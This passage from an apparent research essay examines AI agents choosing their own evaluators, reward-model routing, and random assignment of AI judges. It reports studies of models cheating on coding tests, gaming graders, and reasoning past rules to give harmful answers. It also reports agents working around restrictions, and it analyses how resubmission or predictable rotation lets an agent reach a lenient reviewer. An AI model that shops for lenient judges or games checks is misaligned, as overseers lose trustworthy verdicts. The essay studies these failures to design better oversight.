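The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and OpenAI did not release these versions of o3. Højmark and colleagues also found that a model sometimes recognised the test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted, which can make a reward-seeking model look well behaved. Still, the results fill a gap left by the other experiments. A model that follows whatever it believes the grader rewards would have a reason to prefer a grader who rewards easier things, though nobody let these models choose their grader.

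### Checks that agents write themselves

An agent that writes the tests for its own code is, in a sense, choosing its evaluator. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write checks and found that the checks were mostly too strict, although one would expect an agent's tests of its own code to be lenient.

The researchers gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks. For each task, the model had to write a program that would accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one, rather than do the task itself. They then ran each program on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all, some of which were attempts to exploit gaps in the checking.

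The models' checks accepted 4% to 21% of incorrect solutions (their leniency) and only 21% to 70% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, which did best overall, accepted 5% of incorrect solutions and 67% of correct ones.

The checks were less discerning than these figures suggest. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected everything for a given task. Such a check has zero leniency, but only because it rejects good and bad work alike.

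The agents could test their checks on solutions they wrote before submitting the checks, but this often failed to reveal the problem. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query the task allowed. Its test solution left out the same query, so the test could not expose the omission, and the finished check rejected all nine correct solutions. In other cases, the agent never confirmed that any correct solution would pass.

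In confirmatory testing, an author checks work against the same assumptions that produced it. Such a check can catch errors in other people's work but miss the author's own. For example, if an agent misunderstands what a program should do and writes both the program and its tests from that misunderstanding, the tests might reject most faulty programs by other authors but will pass the agent's own. *VerifierBench* did not measure this directly, because its agents wrote checks for other solutions and had no task of their own to pass.

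People write lenient checks too. Before running the experiment, Yin and colleagues audited the existing checks for 267 tasks and discarded 45 tasks because of confirmed defects. In 35 of those tasks, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use checks they designed themselves. Before starting work, GPT-5.5 read the rules of a simulated workplace and designed one to three AI judges. The researchers froze the design so the agent could not relax it later. If the judges failed an attempt, the agent tried once more, and the system normally kept the first attempt unless the second scored clearly better.

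These judges also erred on the strict side, and agents that used them did better than agents without them. This may be partly because the judges examined what the agent had changed, such as records in a database, as well as its account of what it had done. Other AI judges rely heavily on the agent's account. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-using agents wrongly accepted work three times as often as they wrongly rejected it, and tended to miss failures when the agent claimed success.

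Asgari and colleagues then added some outside supervision, using correct verdicts on ten tasks to imitate an expert who grades an agent's early work. The system used six of the verdicts to help choose which judges to keep and how to combine their scores, and the other four to test the result. It adopted a change only if the change made it agree with more of those four verdicts and caused no additional wrongful passes or failures. This produced a small but consistent improvement.

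Ten verdicts take little effort to collect, but they can't rule out much leniency. A set of judges that passes 20% of faulty work still has a 41% chance of rejecting all four attempts if all four are faulty. Its leniency is more likely to go unnoticed if some of the four are sound.

In both studies, the agents had little reason to write easy checks. No reward in *VerifierBench* depended on passing one's own check, and in the other study the judges mainly decided whether to try again. The strictness both studies found may not last if passing earns a reward. Asgari and colleagues cite work by Asadolahi and colleagues showing that agents score their own work too highly when it is wrong. The inflation grows when agents store these experiences and learn from them later.

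### Does training for oversight remove the pull?

Developers can try to train a model to support oversight even when a lenient evaluator would bring more reward. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains how its models should behave and why, and the company uses it in training. When a model's aims conflict, the constitution generally prioritizes safety, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model that followed it should not pick a reviewer for overlooking faults.

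Teaching models the reasons behind good behaviour seems to reduce misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas then fell to almost nothing. Training on documents about the constitution also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised scores on the test but not in separate audits, which suggests that the models had learned how to pass the test more than the principle behind it.

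Researchers have also trained models to be easier to monitor. Golchin and Wetter describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to report their own scheming. This training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that training an observer to predict the behaviour of Qwen3.6-27B also made the model easier for other methods to monitor. Neither kind of training necessarily affects which monitor a model would choose.

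Good behaviour learned in one setting may not appear in another. Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. A required review is also a restriction, so these cases are closer to the choice a coding agent faces than any test with invented dilemmas.

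Later training can also work against what a model has been taught. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, a constitution of five rules, including being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used documents about the rules, then example answers, and finally rewards from an AI judge for following the rules. After that, they rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

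In one experiment, the model practised on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The researchers measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Without training on the constitution, the model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, but they still cheated less than the original model on simple writing tasks with an obvious grading flaw, so the effect of the earlier training had not been completely lost.

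The other experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, and the models with a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, there was little difference between them. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so that rule did not cause it.

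For the models with a constitution, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One model treated a prison-style blade as "just a small weapon". Monitors also caught a smaller share of these models' cheating on the coding tasks. Training a model on rules may therefore make its violations harder to catch without making them much rarer.

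Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here, unlike in Kutasov and colleagues' study. This could be because Khursheed and colleagues used a much smaller model, grounded their reasons in American interests, and directly rewarded rule-breaking.

An agent with a rule against gaming evaluations could excuse choosing a lenient reviewer even more easily. It can reason that the lenient reviewer is faster, which is true, and that a small change doesn't need a security review. If the company then trains the agent on that reviewer's approvals, it rewards the choice the rule was meant to prevent. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for obeying the constitution alongside tasks that rewarded cheating, the models cheated just as much.

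## What is gained by letting an AI choose its judge?

Overseers are good at different things, so matching each piece of work to a suitable one can make oversight cheaper and more accurate. Litigants in Waco lost an experienced patent judge to the random draw, and a company that assigned AI judges at random could lose expertise in the same way. Researchers have built several systems that choose among overseers, and most beat random choice. Whether such a system would drift toward lenient overseers depends largely on what it is rewarded for.

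### Different judges for different work

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with those that don't. Reasoning made verdicts much more accurate on tasks such as maths and coding. On simpler evaluations it helped little or even did harm, and it always cost a lot more. A company on a fixed budget therefore does better if it saves the reasoning judges for work that needs them.

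Choice can matter more when the pool is large. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models pick one of 50 reward models for each of 400 test questions. A pick counted as a success if the reward model clearly favoured the best of four responses. GPT-5.1's picks succeeded 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model and 78.4% for random picks. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%.

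In the full system, the selector also relies on developers' descriptions of their own reward models, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading description could skew its choices. A developer could get its reward model chosen more often by exaggerating the model's strengths, much as Judge Albright attracted patent cases by advertising for them.

Choosing among AI judges can improve accuracy, but it doesn't always. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, used a small set of items with known answers to find out which judges added information that the judges already in use didn't provide. On one test of preferences between responses, their method reached 73.3% accuracy using about 3.5 judges per item, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge and 66.9% for all seven. On another set of preferences, the method kept just one judge because adding others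 wasn't worthwhile.

### Choosing a teacher to learn from

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest theoretical case for choice. It studies an agent that tries to do something valuable but can't see how valuable its results are. The agent can ask teachers, who know the values but make mistakes.

They call this problem a hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the payoffs. Here the payoffs are hidden. The problem consists of:

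- a set of items, each with a utility U(i) that the agent can't observe
- a set of arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities
- a set of teachers, each with a reliability β and a cost f
- a rule for picking which two items a teacher compares
- a discount factor γ, which makes later utility count for less.

At each step, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees the item and receives the utility without seeing how much it received. If it asks a teacher, it pays the cost and learns which of two items the teacher prefers. The teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

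σ(β(U(i) − U(j))).

A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always names the better item. The agent tries to maximise its total discounted utility minus what it pays the teachers.

The paper's example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, but the system doesn't know these values. At the ICLR conference, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% about theory, so the average paper is worth 6.6. At ICML, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks, for an average of 5.6, so ICLR is the better recommendation. If application papers were worth only 6, ICML would be slightly better, by 5.2 to 5.0.

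The system can consult three professors, with reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, but the student reads no paper on a day when the system asks one of them. Professor 3 is the most reliable, but would prefer application papers to benchmark papers whether application papers were worth 8 or 6, so the answer can't settle which conference is better. A less reliable professor makes mistakes more often when two values are close, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the values are. For example, a professor with a reliability of 0.5 would pick application papers 82% of the time if they were worth 8 and 62% of the time if they were worth 6.

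Freedman and colleagues conclude that the noisy Professor 2 can sometimes be more informative than Professor 3. The principle is right, but Professor 2 illustrates it poorly. At a reliability of 0.01, the two figures would be 50.75% and 50.25%, and it would take roughly 40,000 answers to tell them apart.

They tested the idea on 20 versions of this task, running each 25 times for 1,000 steps. One agent chose which professor to ask. Another chose when to ask but got a random professor. The first agent consistently earned more and estimated the papers' values much more accurately, while the second usually failed to find the best conference.

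Random choice was bound to do badly here because one in three professors gave worthless answers. The second agent also seems not to have known which professor had answered, so it couldn't ignore Professor 1. Some of the advantage may have come from knowing who answered, which an agent could also know under random assignment.

### Why this agent doesn't seek approval

A teacher's answer never adds to the agent's reward. The expected reward for pulling an arm is the average utility of the items it produces, and the reward for asking a teacher is −f, whatever the answer. Even if a professor praised every theory paper, those papers would still be worth 1 to the student. An answer helps the agent only by leading to a better recommendation, so the agent looks for informative teachers. It treats feedback as evidence, unlike the agents that drift because approval is their reward.

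This works only if, among other conditions, all the teachers share the same values. In the earlier career example, the mother and father gave different answers, so the child chose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues assume there are no such disagreements and leave combining conflicting values to other research.

The agent also has to know how reliable each teacher is. The paper shows how to estimate this from teachers' answers to the same comparison, but the method requires at least one comparison where the better item is already known.

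Another limitation, more important for code review, is that these teachers always choose between two items, so they can be unreliable but not lenient. A reviewer who passes all sound changes and 40% of faulty ones errs only by approving faulty changes. An agent that modelled this reviewer as merely noisy would misinterpret the approvals.

Even an agent trying to find the truth may ask too rarely if asking lowers its reward. In a second test, the agent chose between two Covid-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and its "teachers" were three kinds of infection test. The agent that chose its tests identified the best vaccine, but a program that picked among the three options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward, probably because it avoided the penalty for testing. A coding agent with a similar reward could learn to skip review even if it had no preference for lenient reviewers.

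### Choosing a reward model during training

When developers train a language model on feedback, the feedback is the reward, so the protection in the previous example disappears. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit algorithm during training to choose one of four reward models for each batch of 16 requests. The language model writes 30 responses to each request, the chosen reward model scores them, and the language model trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses.

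The algorithm picks the reward model k with the highest value of

c·θ_k + α√(cᵀA_k⁻¹c).

Here c is a numerical summary of the batch, taken from the policy's representation of the requests. The first term uses the learned weights θ_k to predict the credit from reward model k on such requests. The second term is a bonus, scaled by α, for reward models the algorithm has rarely tried on similar requests. A_k records those past trials.

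After each batch, the algorithm gets credit equal to the negative of the policy's training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a lower loss means more credit. The algorithm is separate from the policy, so the policy doesn't choose its overseer directly, but the policy's loss determines which choices the algorithm repeats.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on three reasoning tests, covering common sense, school maths and a wide range of exam subjects.

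| Source of the feedback | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model chosen by LASeR | 76.3% |
| Pairs on which the four reward models agreed most | 75.4% |
| Single reward model with the best leaderboard score | 74.9% |
| Reward model chosen at random for each batch | 74.7% |
| Each reward model alone, averaged | 73.6% |

Choosing a reward model at random scored 1.6 percentage points lower than LASeR. It still beat the average result from using one reward model alone and almost matched the model ranked highest on the leaderboard. The gap between random choice and LASeR was wider on open-ended requests from real users, where an AI judge gave LASeR a win rate of 78% against random choice and 56% against the top-ranked model. Random choice also needed 25 rounds of training, compared with 10 for LASeR.

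### Does a low loss mean good feedback?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss shows that a reward model gave clear, consistent rankings that the policy could learn from. The algorithm's choices give this some support. Without access to the reward models' leaderboard scores, it used the one strongest at reasoning for about half of the maths requests and favoured others for creative writing.

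But the loss can also reward agreement with the policy. For a pair of responses A and B, let m measure how far the policy has moved toward A, relative to B, since the previous round of training. If the reward model prefers A, the main part of the loss is −log σ(m). If it prefers B, this is −log σ(−m). The second loss minus the first is m. When m is 1, a reward model that prefers A produces a loss of 0.31, and one that prefers B produces a loss of 1.31, whichever response is better. The policy trains on the batch before the algorithm receives credit, but a single batch usually changes m only a little.

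On the reasoning tests, the loss has a second term that is lower when the policy was already likely to write the preferred response. This term also favours a reward model that gives high scores to what the policy already tends to do. In code review, this would be like favouring a reviewer who mostly asks for changes the agent was about to make.

How much this matters depends on whether the policy is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the policy starts training with some ability to tell good responses from bad ones. When they tested Llama-3-8B on pairs with known answers, it assigned a slightly higher probability to the better response in most cases. Agreement with such a policy is some evidence, though weak, that a reward model is right. But if the policy is consistently wrong about some kind of work, selecting for agreement favours reward models that share its mistake. The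 researchers warn that the algorithm could wrongly favour a reward model built from the same model as the policy.

They also tested unreliable reward models by adding random noise to the scores on maths problems. At one noise level, LASeR's accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a method that used the reward models in a fixed order. This is an advantage, but random noise is the easiest fault for this signal to detect, because it makes the rankings inconsistent and hard to learn. A reward model that always preferred longer responses would be harder to detect, because its rankings would be consistent and easy to learn. Such biases do occur. Feng and colleagues found that policies trained on GPT-5's scores wrote responses about 30% longer than policies trained partly on fixed rules.

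Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving the algorithm credit for correct answers, using the difference in correctness between the preferred and rejected responses. Average accuracy dropped to 73.9%, lower than with random choice. One possible reason is that the credit is zero for every pair in which both responses are right or both are wrong, so the signal is accurate but too sparse to guide the choice. The loss still distinguishes between reward models on those pairs.

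### Giving credit for agreement with known answers

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, found a more effective way to use correct answers. Their system, BayesianRouter, learns about the reward models before the policy's training begins. They ran four reward models on 50,402 pairs of responses that people had already compared, and recorded which reward models agreed with the people. The router then learned to give a higher score s to a reward model that was right than to one that was wrong about the same pair, by minimising

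−log σ(s_right − s_wrong).

The router uses these scores as its starting estimates. During the policy's training, it updates them using the negative loss, as LASeR does. It chooses a reward model separately for each pair of responses. To keep exploring, it draws a plausible value for each reward model based on its current estimates and picks the model with the highest value. Wu and Lu found that LASeR's algorithm often settled on a single reward model after a few batches.

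The routers were then tested on 2,939 pairs with known answers. For each pair, at least one of the four reward models was right, so a perfect router would score 100%.

| How the reward model was chosen | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| At random | 84.5% |
| LASeR | 85.5% |
| BayesianRouter, using the loss only | 85.7% |
| Best single reward model every time | 87.7% |
| BayesianRouter, using known answers only | 87.9% |
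| BayesianRouter, using both | 88.2% |

Routing by the loss was only about one percentage point better than random choice, and worse than using the best reward model every time. Routing by known answers added about two more points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the router that used known answers had been trained on thousands of examples in advance, while the others started with none. The differences among the top three are also small. Adding the loss to the known answers corrected about nine more pairs out of 2,939.

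The benefit was much larger when the test resembled the router's training examples. On pairs from one of the training datasets, the router trained on known answers was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model and 79.8% for random choice. On unfamiliar questions about following precise instructions, it did slightly worse than random choice. Known answers therefore help most when they come from the kind of work the overseers will see.

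Wu and Lu also compared the chosen reward model's loss on each pair with the average loss across all four reward models. This adjusted for how hard each pair was and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7%, almost as high as with known answers. The result is good evidence that the loss can carry useful information. But if the four losses come from the same version of the policy, a reward model gets a lower loss when it agrees with the direction in which the policy has moved. The method probably worked because the policy was mostly moving the right way, and it would be least reliable where the policy was going wrong. It also requires running every reward model, which loses much of the reduction in computation from choosing one.

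Known answers can guide the choice of AI judges after training too. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate predictor for each of ten AI judges to estimate when it would agree with human experts. For each text, their system picks the judges with the highest estimates and weights them accordingly. Its scores matched human rankings better than those of any single judge or fixed panel. However, the predictors use features such as word count and readability, which the writer controls. An agent that learned how the predictors worked could write in a style that got it a favourable panel, even though the selector was rewarded only for accuracy.

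In both sets of experiments, changing what the selector was rewarded for mattered more than adding a selector. With the same algorithm and reward models, LASeR scored 1.6 percentage points above random choice using one signal and 0.9 below it using another. In Wu and Lu's test, choosing by the loss scored 1.2 points above random choice, and choosing by known answers scored 3.4 above it.

The signal could also determine whether the choice drifts toward leniency, as the three code reviewers from the beginning show. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty and every reviewer passes all the sound ones. The quick reviewer approves 94% of the changes and the security reviewer 90.5%, so a selector that gets credit for approvals will learn to use the quick reviewer. A selector that gets credit for correct verdicts will instead learn to use the security reviewer, whose verdicts are right 99.5%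 of the time, compared with 96% for the quick reviewer. To give credit for correct verdicts, the company would have to find out which of the approved changes were faulty, for example by having experts recheck some of them.

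## What would random assignment do for AI feedback?

Random assignment takes the choice of overseer away from the AI, and it works even if nobody knows which overseers are lenient. Unlike the selectors described earlier, it requires only a pool of overseers, without any known answers. Randomly assigning judges to patent suits filed in Waco cut new patent suits in the district by about 70%. But an AI can resubmit the same work far more often than a patent owner can refile a lawsuit, so a company also has to control what happens before and after the assignment.

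### A procedure for drawing an AI judge

A company could assign its AI judges in five steps:

1. The AI submits its finished work, and the system saves a copy that the AI can't change.
2. A router outside the AI's control draws an AI judge from a pool. The company sets the pool and the odds in advance.
3. The AI judge passes or refuses the saved copy.
4. The system logs the work, the verdict, the odds of the draw, and the AI judge's model version and instructions.
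5. Refusals stay on the record. If the AI tries again, the system links the new version to the old one and counts the attempt against a limit.

The AI has to finish its work before it is assigned an AI judge, because otherwise it could tailor the work to that judge. The router also has to ignore anything the AI controls, such as a label that would send a change to an easier pool.

Suppose the pool has n AI judges with equal odds, and judge i passes work y with probability f_i(y). If each pass earns a reward of 1, the AI's expected reward is

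(1/n) Σ f_i(y).

The AI chooses y but can't change each judge's 1/n chance of being assigned. It therefore always faces the pool's average standard, and the process is unriggable with respect to the choice of judge. Training also can't reinforce seeking out lenient AI judges, because no action makes getting one more likely.

When judges are assigned at random, the AI can still learn to please most of them. If confident comments in the code sway most of the AI judges, those comments raise the average pass rate, and training will favour them.

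### One lenient judge in five

Suppose four AI judges each pass 5% of flawed work and a fifth passes 90%, and that they err independently.

| Who decides | Flawed work that passes |
|---|---|
| The AI judge that the AI chooses | 90% |
| One AI judge drawn at random | 22% |
| Two different AI judges drawn at random, who must both agree | 2% |
| A majority of all five | 1.3% |

The 22% is the average of the five judges' pass rates for flawed work, and the lenient judge accounts for 18 of those 22 points. If two randomly assigned judges must both approve, the average falls to just under 2%. Six of the ten possible pairs contain only strict judges and pass 0.25% of flawed work, while the four that include the lenient judge pass 4.5%. A majority vote of all five passes slightly less flawed work but takes five reviews instead of two. Requiring both judges to approve also blocks more sound work.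 If each judge passes 95% of it, a pair passes only about 90%.

A company that knew which judge was lenient could remove it and get 5% from a single review. Random assignment is mainly useful as protection for a company that doesn't know. LASeR's random baseline shows the same trade-off, since it beat the average single reward model but not the informed choice.

Random assignment also affects how carefully the AI works. In the earlier example, the AI gave up 0.6 of the reward for passing when it worked carefully. If sound work always passes, care adds only 0.1 to the AI's expected reward when it can choose the lenient judge, so training favours careless work. With a random draw, care adds 0.78, which is more than the AI gives up.

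During training, it's better to draw one AI judge for each request than one for each response. GRPO compares responses to the same request, so if each response gets its own draw, a flawed one can outscore the others just because it drew the lenient judge. In the five-judge example, differences between the judges account for about two-thirds of the variance in the scores of flawed responses. The AI can't exploit the random draw, but the noise slows learning. If one judge scores every response to a request, its leniency raises all the scores and largely cancels out in the comparison.

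### Resubmission brings shopping back

Most of the protection from random assignment disappears if the AI can draw a new overseer after every refusal. A flawed piece of work has a 78% chance of failing each time, so its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%.

| What happens after each refusal, up to five attempts | Flawed work that eventually passes |
|---|---|
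| New draw from the judges who haven't yet refused it | 92% |
| New draw from all five | 71% |
| Back to the same judge, who decides afresh | 38% |
| Back to the same judge, who repeats its verdict | 22% |
| New draw of two judges, who must both agree | 9% |

Sending refused work to a judge who hasn't seen it has the worst result, because the work is sure to reach the lenient judge unless another judge passes it first. It is much safer to return the work to the judge who refused it, as the Northern District of Illinois does with refiled lawsuits.

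The 71% figure assumes that an AI judge makes a new decision each time, but the problem doesn't depend on this. Even if the strict judges never erred and every judge repeated its verdicts, five draws would include the lenient judge 67% of the time, and about 60% of flawed work would pass. The AI would also have less reason to be careful. With five fresh draws, care adds only 0.29 to the expected reward, less than the 0.6 the AI gives up by being careful.

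A limit on attempts helps, but has to be low. Flawed work passes 39% of the time with two fresh draws and 53% with three. Authors need to resubmit work after fixing it, so a better rule might return the new version to the same judge with the earlier refusal and a list of changes. The limit should also apply to the whole task the user requested, because an agent could reset a limit on each file or change by splitting or rewriting the work.

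### How much AI judges differ

Real AI judges can be about equally accurate and still err in opposite directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, with the correct answers provided. They tested each model with three sets of instructions and two levels of reasoning effort, and accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But on questions where nearly all of these combinations agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting correct ones.

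These figures show the direction of the mistakes, not how much flawed work got through. A model that rarely errs can have low leniency even if its only errors are passing flawed work. Another Gemini model wrote the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured answers from its own model family. A company that compared these models only on accuracy would still miss the difference.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found a similar problem with scores. Twelve AI judges marked 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most generous gave 30 points more than the human graders, and the harshest gave 189 fewer. Yet all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because a correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 100 points off every essay. On English essays, the average marks of two trained people differed by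 about 1% of the scale, while those of the AI judges differed by 15% to 33%.

### How often they make the same mistakes

A second opinion helps less if the second AI judge tends to miss the same faults. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

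effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of AI judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If they err independently, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If they always make the same mistakes, φ is 1 and nine count as one. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an enormous panel would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli chose many items that divided people, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

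Other 2026 studies found similar overlap. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, were worth about 2.6. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) compared three models from different companies with people who had voted on which of two chatbot answers was better. All three models disagreed with the voter on the same comparison 15.8% of the time, whereas this would have happened 3.5% of the time if their disagreements had been independent. Each comparison had only one voter, though, so the voter may sometimes have been wrong.

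In the five-judge example, a correlation of 0.39 among the strict judges would raise the chance that two of them both pass a flawed change from 0.25% to 2.1%. For two judges drawn at random from all five, the chance would rise from 2% to about 3%. A single judge drawn at random would still pass 22% of flawed changes, because only one verdict is involved. If all five judges passed the same 5% of flawed work, no voting rule could block that work.

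Shared errors also make it easier to please the whole pool. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse an AI that writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from J judges. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Adding judges shrinks the first term toward zero, but the second approaches ρσ², which the AI can keep exploiting. The paper shows that the upper limit on how much the winning response's score may overstate its quality grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of responses. Going from 10 responses to 1,000 raises this limit by about 70%.

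Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge gives extra credit for the same misleading style, their scores look just as they would if the work were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. The company needs an outside check, such as running the code or asking an expert.

### Panels, rotation and changing prompts

Instead of drawing one AI judge at random, a company can have several judge the same work and combine their verdicts. This helps most when the judges differ in strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models' ratings of a sentence's positivity or toxicity brought them 35% to 37% closer to human ratings. Combining verdicts helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main test, compared with 71.8% for its best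 member, and the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two other tests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also concludes that majority voting doesn't generally make AI judges more reliable. But a company needs known answers to find the best judge, so a panel is a reasonable choice if it has none.

Rotation is cheaper. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, have AI judges take turns, so that each scores an equal share of the work. They compare this with random draws for measuring a model's average score on n tasks, with B scores per task. Let σ_β² be the variance between the model's own responses to a task, σ_γ² the variance in strictness between judges, and σ_ε² the remaining noise. The variance that depends on how the judges are assigned is

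random draws: (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²) / nB

rotation: (σ_β² + σ_ε²) / nB.

The middle term disappears because generous and harsh judges contribute equally often. In a test with five judges and five scores per task, which treated the full panel's ranking as correct, random draws put the wrong model first 33% of the time and rotation did so 20% of the time. Neither method removes a bias that the whole panel shares.

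Zhu and colleagues designed their rotation of judges for benchmarks, where nobody is trying to time a submission. An agent under oversight that knew the order could wait for the lenient judge's turn, like a litigant who files after seeing which judges have already received cases. Random draws are noisier but harder to predict, so they suit oversight better.

A company with only one suitable model can rotate the model's instructions instead, which does change its behaviour. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, wrongful passes made up 81% of errors with brief instructions and 52% with detailed ones. Rotation also makes it harder for an AI to learn the weaknesses of one prompt. But a new prompt adds little independent judgement. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, five judges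 would count as 1.6 independent votes in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

A small change in a prompt's wording can also make a judge unusable. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) told models grading a programming exam to be harsh and never give partial credit for code that didn't run correctly. This made 14 of 17 open models too inaccurate to use, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. On a second exam, the same instructions improved seven models that had been too generous. A company should therefore test each prompt on its own kind of work before adding it to a rotation.

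### Measuring leniency and correcting it

As in Waco, random assignment separates a reviewer's standards from the mix of work it receives. Economists rely on such assignment to study courts and patent offices, and *Leniency Designs* (2025) is a manual for this research. It explains that random assignment also lets researchers study the effects of a decision. A company could similarly check whether changes randomly assigned to a strict reviewer caused fewer bugs later.

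Let s be the share of work that is sound, g_i the share of sound work that judge i passes, and f_i its leniency. Its approval rate is

a_i = s·g_i + (1 − s)·f_i.

With random assignment, s is the same for every judge apart from chance. Suppose each of the five AI judges receives 200 changes, 10% of them flawed, and all of them pass every sound change. The strict judges should approve about 90.5% and the lenient one about 99%, a gap nearly four times its standard error. The gap alone wouldn't prove leniency, since the strict judges might be refusing sound work. To find out, the company could have experts recheck a random sample of each judge's approvals. In this example, about 9% of the lenient judge's approvals would be flawed, compared with about 0.6% of a strict judge's.

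AI judges are easier to compare than human ones because a company can give them all the same test cases. Random assignment is still useful for measuring AI judges on real work without running every judge on everything. Human reviewers can't all review every change, so random assignment may be the only practical way to compare them fairly.

Once a company knows a judge is lenient, it can retrain the judge, change its passing score or remove it. Adjusting scores is less reliable than removing the judge. Sunkavalli examined a harsh AI judge of essays. With a passing mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. Using 100 human-graded essays to correct for the judge's average severity reduced that share to 10%, but raised the share of essays that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The correction made the judge more accurate overall but also more lenient, which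 would be a bad trade for a safety reviewer.

Measurements also go out of date when providers update their models. Sunkavalli compared older and newer models from the same provider in five cases and found that average scores moved by 19 to 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A company should keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it after each update.

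### Keeping expertise: the example of peer review

A draw that gives every reviewer an equal chance ignores that some know more about the work than others. Scientific conferences have the same problem because each paper needs reviewers who understand it. Software usually matches papers to reviewers using the reviewers' publications and their bids, which list the papers they would like to review. Some reviewers have abused bidding so they could praise their friends' papers. Others may try to get papers they dislike so they can reject them.

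Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, limit this by capping the probability of every pairing. Let S_rp measure how well reviewer r suits paper p, and let F_rp be the probability that r reviews p. The first step of their algorithm finds the probabilities that maximise Σ S_rp F_rp, subject to three conditions:

- the probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviewers it needs
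- the probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take
- no F_rp exceeds its cap Q_rp.

However much a reviewer lies about their interests, their chance of getting a particular paper can't exceed the cap.

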